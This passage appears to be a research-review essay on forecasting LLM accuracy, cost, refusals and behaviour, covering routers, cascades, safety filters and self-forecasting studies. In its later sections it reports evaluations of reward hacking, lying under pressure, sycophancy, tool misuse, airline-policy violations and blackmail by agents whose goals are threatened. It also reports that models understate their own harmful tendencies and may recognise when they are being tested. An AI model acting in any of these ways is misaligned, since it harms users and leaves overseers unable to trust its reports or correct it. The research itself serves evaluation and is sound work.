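The table shows results on MATH. Every method takes the most common of five answers, and the router's costs include reading each question with all five options.

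| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Router based on item response theory | 92.0% | $38.60 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 92.4% | $77.88 |
| Perfect router | 95.7% | $6.44 |

With λ = 0.1, the probe router matches the accuracy of high reasoning at 69% lower cost. But using medium reasoning for every question, which requires no forecasts, costs 71% less than high reasoning and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy. The router is 0.7 points more accurate than medium reasoning and costs $0.78 more. With λ = 0, the router does better than any single option and still costs 35% less than high reasoning.

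Forecasting from agreement uses the most compute of any method, because it has to run every option and collect five answers from each before it can choose one. The probe router also relies on self-estimates, but it gets them before the run and with very little compute.

The router did not save money on GSM8K, where it cost $0.47 to reach 94.5% accuracy and one of the small models reached the same accuracy for $0.43. Lugoloobi and colleagues also report results for many values of λ, but a user has to choose one before seeing the results.

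Other evidence also suggests comparing routers with simple baselines. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites LLMRouterBench, a comparison in which several sophisticated routers did not consistently beat such baselines.

### Trying a cheap model first

A cascade runs a cheap model first and escalates the task to a more expensive model if the cheap model's confidence is low. The user has to pay for the first run to get the forecast, but that run costs little and often produces an answer worth keeping.

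Suppose the cheap model costs c₁ per task, the expensive one costs c₂, and both methods send a share s of the tasks to the expensive model. If a routing forecast costs a, the average costs are

cascade: c₁ + sc₂

router: a + (1 − s)c₁ + sc₂

The router is cheaper when sc₁ is greater than a. This is the same as the earlier condition for a filter, with s in place of r and c₁ in place of b, because the router acts as a filter in front of the cheap model.

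Suppose the expensive model costs $1 per task, the cheap one 5 cents and a forecast half a cent. If both methods send 30 out of 100 tasks to the expensive model, the cascade costs $35 and the router costs $34. The cascade would cost the same as the router if it could use the cheap model's answers to escalate one fewer task without losing accuracy. If the cheap model instead costs 50 cents, the cascade costs $80 and the router $65.50. The cascade would then have to escalate about half as many tasks as the router to cost the same.

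Cascades work well when the first model is very cheap and its answers are good evidence of whether it has succeeded. Routing is better when the first run is expensive or slow, or when most tasks will need the stronger model anyway.

Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks covering knowledge, maths and code. Two-model cascades that used a confidence score to decide when to pass a question to the second model were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing three or more models added at most 0.43 points and usually added nothing. He didn't compare cascades with routers, so his results don't show which is better.

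Bouchard's experiment also compares self-estimates with trained predictors after the run. The table averages the gain from two-model cascades over the five benchmarks.

| Score used to decide when to escalate | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities, no training | 5.5 points |
| Token probabilities, trained to predict whether the current model is right | 5.3 points |
| Embedding of question and answer, trained to predict the same | 4.1 points |
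| Token probabilities, trained to predict the benefit of escalating | 5.6 points |
| Embedding of question and answer, trained to predict the same benefit | 5.6 points |

The first row uses the model's average certainty, based on its token probabilities. This self-estimate adds almost no computation and did about as well as the best trained predictors, though Bouchard still needed graded answers to set the thresholds for escalation.

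The predictor that used embeddings improved when it learned to predict the benefit of escalating, because low confidence in the cheap model is a good reason to escalate only if the expensive model is likely to do better. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) writes the expected cost of sending a task straight to the expensive model as c₂ + P(1 − p₂), where p₂ is its chance of success and P is the penalty for failure. By the same formula, the cheap model's expected cost is c₁ + P(1 − p₁). The expensive model is the better choice when

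P(p₂ − p₁) > c₂ − c₁

If a cheap model has a 10% chance of success and an expensive one has a 12% chance, paying an extra 95 cents for the expensive model is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than $47.50. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports such a case on PopQA, a set of factual questions, where escalating to the expensive model was the wrong remedy because both models lacked the necessary knowledge.

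Bouchard gives a formula for how much a confidence score improves on escalating the same number of tasks at random. Let π₁ and π₂ be the accuracies of the cheap and expensive models. Let A₁ be the AUROC of the cheap model's confidence for its own success, and A₂ the AUROC of that same confidence for the expensive model's success. Averaged over all possible shares of escalated tasks, the gain in accuracy is

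π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − 0.5) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − 0.5)

Suppose the models are right 60% and 80% of the time, A₁ is 0.75 and A₂ is 0.65. The gain is 0.060 − 0.024, or 3.6 percentage points. If the confidence mainly reflects how hard a task is for both models, A₂ might be 0.80. The gain then falls to 1.2 percentage points, even though the cheap model forecasts its own success just as well.

Bouchard confirmed this with simulated scores that all predicted the current model's success with an AUROC of 0.90. As he made the scores depend more on difficulty shared with the other models, the gain over random escalation on one set of factual questions fell from 3.2 points to −1.8. Information specific to one model is therefore especially useful in a cascade, even if it adds little to an ordinary forecast of success.

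A cascade also fails if the cheap model's confidence is uninformative. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that token-level certainty in the small models it tested was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so no threshold on that certainty could identify which answers to escalate.

### Filtering before the run and checking after it

A team can use both an external filter and the system's own confidence. The filter rejects unpromising tasks before the run, and the system's confidence then helps decide whether to use each result. The cost is still a + (1 − r)b if reporting confidence adds nothing to the cost of a run.

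In the data-wrangling study, the assessor let through 13,481 tasks that GPT-3 got right and 6,004 that it got wrong. If a threshold on GPT-3's own confidence then removed 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, about 12,130 right and 1,200 wrong answers would remain, an accuracy of 91%. The team would still have avoided 21.5% of the runs. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this combination. The threshold might work less well after the assessor than on the full set, because the assessor would already have removed many of the most obvious failures.

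The two thresholds have to be set together, because a filter set without accounting for the check would reject bugs worth attempting. In the earlier example, a good fix gains the developer 1.5 hours and a bad one loses 3, including an hour of waiting, so the threshold without a check is 3 / (1.5 + 3), or 67%. If a check caught every bad fix, the developer would lose only the hour of waiting on each failure, and the threshold would fall to 1 / (1.5 + 1), or 40%. If the check caught half of the bad fixes and accepted all the good ones, the developer would lose an average of two hours per failure, and the threshold would be 2 / (1.5 + 2), or 57%.

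The same idea works with several models. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that a router can choose from many models but can't change its choice after seeing the answer, while a standard cascade can reconsider an answer but can't freely choose the next model. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) combines the two in a method called cascade routing. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) explains that this method chooses the best model again at each step and can skip or reorder models. The survey also describes a simpler version in which a router makes the first choice and a classifier checks only the cheap model's answers, so the team doesn't pay to check the strong model's answers.

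For a coding agent, the second stage is likely to be the weak point. In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, ordinary reviewers ranked finished fixes little better than chance. A check that weak can't catch many bad fixes without also discarding many good ones, so the developer has little reason to attempt riskier bugs. Running the project's tests would usually be a better second stage, if the tests cover the bug.

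## Forecasting more than correctness

A fix that passes every test may still not be worth it if the agent ran up a large bill or deleted a customer's data along the way. Zhou and colleagues' fifth premise is that a system's confidence generally covers only its performance, whereas a developer can build an external predictor for any measurable outcome. One of their examples is whether a marketing speech sells the product.

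Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of fixing a bug, and the developer gains 1.5 hours from a success and loses 3 from a failure. Delegating the bug saves 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.05 hours on average. But suppose the agent might also delete data that would take 200 hours to restore. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected loss is 2 hours, so the developer should fix the bug without the agent. Delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of deletion is below 1.05 / 200, or about 0.5%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of correctness doesn't show whether the risk is above or below that threshold.

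Confidence can also be narrow because it is a single number. A system might be able to report more about its chance of being right than one percentage conveys, and asking it more questions could elicit that information. But a better forecast of correctness still wouldn't predict whether the system will delete data.

### Fitting a predictor to another outcome

An assessor can keep the same inputs when the outcome changes, but it needs new labels. Zhou and colleagues describe a company that wants to stop its chatbot from producing text or images that break a safety policy. A filter for this could be built as follows:

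1. Collect prompts and the chatbot's responses to them.
2. Have people or a classifier label each response as breaking the policy or not.
3. Train a model to forecast the label from the prompt and from the safety scores of past responses to similar prompts.
4. Reject a new prompt if the forecast risk is above a threshold.

*PredictaBoard* proposes fitting assessors to safety and bias scores in the same way. These assessors would take little compute and would supplement the chatbot's own training and the filters on finished responses. The paper also warns that people may trust a system too much because it has an assessor.

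Zhou and colleagues give no results for their filter, and some published filters forecast something slightly different. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) classifies prompts as harmful or harmless. Its average F1 score on six public benchmarks was 81.2, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, the next best system. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. But a chatbot may refuse a harmful prompt, and a filter trained on prompt labels gives the same forecast whether the chatbot always or never refuses such prompts.

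*SafeSwitch* (2025) forecasts whether a model's response will be unsafe by combining two probes. One estimates whether the request is unsafe and the other whether the model will comply, since an unsafe response requires both. Probes on the last few layers' hidden states at the end of the prompt reached F1 scores above 85%. The compliance probes improved when they were also given the first tokens of the response.

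The most common self-estimates, such as the probability of an answer's tokens, don't cover safety, as the premise says. But probes can, and they are a form of self-estimation, so the premise is wrong if it means that no self-estimate can cover safety.

### Asking a system about refusals

One can also ask a system to forecast aspects of its behaviour other than correctness. This works best when the behaviour is a direct response to a single prompt. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then sent the same requests in a fresh session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast correctly 95.7% of the time, with an ECE of only 0.017. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 93.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Llama erred mainly by forecasting refusals too often.

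The forecasts were much less accurate on requests that a model refused only some of the time. On requests with a refusal rate between 20% and 40%, accuracy ranged from 56% to 78%. Someone who always forecast compliance on those requests would be right 60% to 80% of the time.

Gondil didn't test an outside forecaster, and the clear cases may have been easy for anyone to forecast. He had assigned each request one of five levels of harm. In his error analysis, requests at the middle level were refused 0.3% of the time, and those at the next level up, "likely harmful", were refused 57% of the time. If a model also refused everything at the top level and nothing at the bottom two, a person who knew only the levels could forecast its refusals with about 93% accuracy. So a developer can use Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its own refusals, but the experiment doesn't show that they are better than an outsider's.

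### Asking an agent what a run will cost

Cost is harder to forecast because it depends on everything the agent does during the run. An agent typically sends its accumulated context back to the model at every step. If it opens a 5,000-token file and then makes 20 more model calls, that file adds 100,000 input tokens to the total, although providers usually charge less for repeated context.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents built on eight models estimate their token use on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent could inspect the code and run commands before giving its estimate. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

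Bai and colleagues argue that the agent is well placed to make this forecast because it can see the code, knows its tools and would plan the work itself. A separate predictor would have to reconstruct all of this. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested that argument in *TokenCast* by comparing an external predictor with the agent's own estimates. Their predictor learns from records of completed runs to estimate how many calls remain and how much each stretch of work will add to the context. It then updates the forecast after every call without using a language model.

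The table shows the average error in thousands of tokens. Search-R1 consists of questions that require searching for information.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Before the run: agent | Before the run: TokenCast | During the run: agent | During the run: TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 | 152 | 144 | 126 | 80 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 221 | 192 | 173 | 124 |
| Search-R1 | GPT-5.4 | 36.9 | 34.2 | 24.2 | 17.6 |
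| | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.0 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 24.0 |

TokenCast's errors were 5% to 24% smaller than the agent's before the run and 27% to 38% smaller during it. The early advantage is not reliable. Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast with the best of four alternatives, including the agent's own estimate, for each combination of four task sets and six models. TokenCast lost 15 of these 24 comparisons before the run but won all 24 during it, when predicting the task's remaining cost.

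The agents' cost ranges were also too narrow. Before each run, the agents and TokenCast gave ranges meant to contain the final cost 90% of the time. The agents' ranges contained it 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for TokenCast's. Some of TokenCast's advantage probably comes from its record of past runs, which a team could also use to recalibrate the agents' estimates.

### Asking a model how it behaves

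A company deciding whether to deploy a model may want to know how often it will lie under pressure or break a rule. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can forecast such rates. The results on subject knowledge described earlier came from one of their nine evaluations. The others covered:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- sycophancy, here giving up a right answer when the user insists on another
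- reward hacking, here choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- misuse of tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy when a customer demands it
- handing such a customer to a human agent
- harmful acts, such as blackmail, by an agent whose goals are under threat

They divided each evaluation into conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model gives up a right answer in that subject. They calculated the correlation between the forecast and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means the forecasts rise and fall exactly with the measured rates, and 0 means they don't track the rates at all. A model that gave the same forecast for every condition scored 0.

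The 12 entries came from nine models, because Blandfort and Pawar tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning. The table averages the correlations over models and evaluations.

| Information given | Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
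| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4, about that model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates in the same conditions | Their average | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself didn't. With the exact items, asking about AI agents in general worked about as well, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the range of chance. A model's answers about itself also matched other models' behaviour almost as closely as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them. The larger models were not detectably better at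 forecasting their own behaviour.

The 0.53 isn't directly comparable with the other figures because it takes more work to get. Averaging other models' results requires running those models through the same conditions, whereas asking a model to forecast its own behaviour takes only a few short calls. Blandfort and Pawar use this average mainly to measure how much of a behaviour models share, not as a standard that self-forecasts must beat. A team that already has the other models' results can still use their average as a forecast.

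### Shared and individual behaviour

Even a perfect forecaster wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain sampling error. The highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could expect is the noise ceiling:

ceiling = √(variance of true rates / variance of measured rates)

Suppose a model's true rates of sycophancy across subjects have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so their variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. Estimating each rate from 20 questions adds a sampling variance of about 0.3 × 0.7 / 20, or 0.0105. The total variance is then 0.033, and the ceiling is √(0.0225 / 0.033), or 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar left out results with a ceiling below about 0.71, where noise accounts for more than half of the measured variation. In the median case, self-forecasts made with the exact items reached 27% of the ceiling and the other models' average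 reached 69%.

The ceiling also helps to estimate how much of a behaviour is specific to one model. If the other models' average has a correlation of r with the model's rates and the ceiling is c, the specific share is

1 − (r / c)²

With r = 0.4 and c = 0.8, for example, three quarters of the variation that isn't noise is specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this share at about 4% for subject knowledge, 10% for reward hacking and as much as 97% for breaking airline policy. These shares depend on which other models are compared.

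| Behaviour | Other models' average | Self-forecast with exact items | Same question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Subject knowledge | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Sycophancy | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Misuse of tools under pressure | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Demographic bias | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Breaking airline policy | −0.09 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

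For reward hacking, a self-forecast can add little to the other models' average, because most models tend to reward hack on the same subjects. Breaking airline policy is a better test of self-knowledge, because the models differ widely in which situations lead them to break the rules. The other models' average was useless there, so accurate self-forecasts could have done far better, but the actual ones reached only 0.11.

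But that result is weak evidence against self-knowledge. Each correlation used only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of a conversation that could run to 40 steps. They may have failed to predict how the conversation would go, rather than how they would react to it.

Self-forecasts contained a little information that the other models' average lacked. After allowing for that average, their correlation with the measured rates was 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.20. Most of this correlation was due to demographic bias and sycophancy. It may come from self-knowledge, or the model may have noticed something in the test items that the other models' behaviour didn't reflect.

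### The favourable bias in self-reports

Models understated how often they would do harm. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description of each evaluation forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they were given the exact items. Their forecasts of subject knowledge were higher for themselves than for AI agents in general.

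If every self-report were 15 points too low, a team could correct the bias by adding 15 points. But when asked about misusing tools under pressure, the models denied in every condition that they would do it. Recalibration can't make a constant answer, such as this denial or forecaster A's 60%, distinguish one case from another. When the models were asked about AI agents in general, their answers varied somewhat, and the correlation rose from 0 to 0.26. Blandfort and Pawar therefore recommend the general question when nobody can measure the behaviour directly.

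They also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour to improve their forecasts about themselves. The models got better at the kind of forecast they were trained on, but the training also changed the behaviour they were forecasting. Suppose a model learns from its record that it gives in to pushback 40% of the time, but the training lowers the real rate to 25%. Its forecast would then describe the model as it was before training. The improvement also didn't carry over widely. Models trained to forecast rates for whole conditions were no better at forecasting from the exact items.

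Fine-tuning a separate copy to make the forecasts would leave the original model unchanged, but the copy would then be acting as an external predictor, and any other model could learn from the same record. When Claude Sonnet 4 received the same history as the model under test, it made better forecasts than that model did.

### Asking for more than confidence

The case for self-estimation is stronger when the outcome is still correctness and the problem is that the model gives only a single number, because it can be asked for other ratings too. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task required, their ability to do it and how pleasant it was.

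For most models, ratings of effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On average, the best rating for each model had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence. That overstates what a user would gain, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues picked the best of the seven ratings after seeing the results. But effort was the best rating often enough to be a sensible first choice. It was most informative on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did better on recalling facts. Ratings such as pleasantness were of little use.

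Effort ratings were also less overoptimistic than confidence ratings when the researchers converted both into probabilities. But someone has to choose a conversion before an effort rating of 3 can mean a 70% chance of success, so a user would still need graded answers to set a threshold.

Averaging all seven ratings made the forecasts worse because it gave useless ratings the same weight as useful ones. A formula trained on graded answers did better. One such method, gradient boosting, raised AUROC over a confidence-only formula by 0.05 to 0.11 for commercial models and 0.11 to 0.17 for open ones. In this hybrid approach, the system supplies the ratings and an external predictor learns how to combine them.

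The ratings can also help before the model answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer every hard question. When it could abstain, it was right on 35.2% of the questions it answered after considering its confidence, and on 39.4% after considering effort instead. But considering effort made almost no difference for the GPT model and did slightly worse than confidence for Llama 3.3 70B.

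These results weaken the case against self-estimation, because some of the poor forecasts in earlier experiments may have come from asking models only for their confidence. A team that rents a model can ask it for an effort rating at almost no extra cost. Unlike training a model to be calibrated, this doesn't require access to its weights.

### The labels that external predictors need

The quality of its labels limits how well an external predictor can forecast a new outcome, and some outcomes are much harder to label than others. A team can read token counts and running times from its logs, but someone has to judge each response for safety. Fairness usually requires comparing many responses, because one rejected loan application doesn't show whether the model treats groups differently. Blandfort and Pawar compared rates between groups using 50 samples on each side, and for 5 of the 12 model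 entries the differences were still too noisy to use.

When a harm is rare, a predictor has few examples to learn from. In the earlier example, the developer should hand over the bug only if the chance of deleted data is below about 0.5%. If an agent completes n independent runs without deleting anything, the 95% upper limit on its deletion rate is roughly 3 / n, so the developer would need about 570 clean runs to be confident the rate is low enough. Even then, a predictor could not learn from those runs which bugs are riskier.

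In Blandfort and Pawar's study, two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did nothing harmful in 20 attempts at each of 24 scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and threats to life. This puts an upper limit of about 0.6% on their average rate of harmful behaviour, but it left no pattern for any forecaster to find. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested, in which case the results would be weak evidence of how they behave in real use.

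A filter's benchmark score is also misleading when harmful prompts are rare in real use. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. On a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful, its F1 is 92%. If only 1 in 1,000 prompts from real users is harmful, then among 100,000 prompts the filter catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and rejects 4,995 harmless ones. Its F1 falls to about 3%, although its error rates haven't changed.

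Labels from other models can fill some of the gaps. A team could learn a good deal about a new model's reward hacking from the measured behaviour of older models. But older models' results would not have helped predict violations of airline policy, so the team would have to test the new model itself for those.
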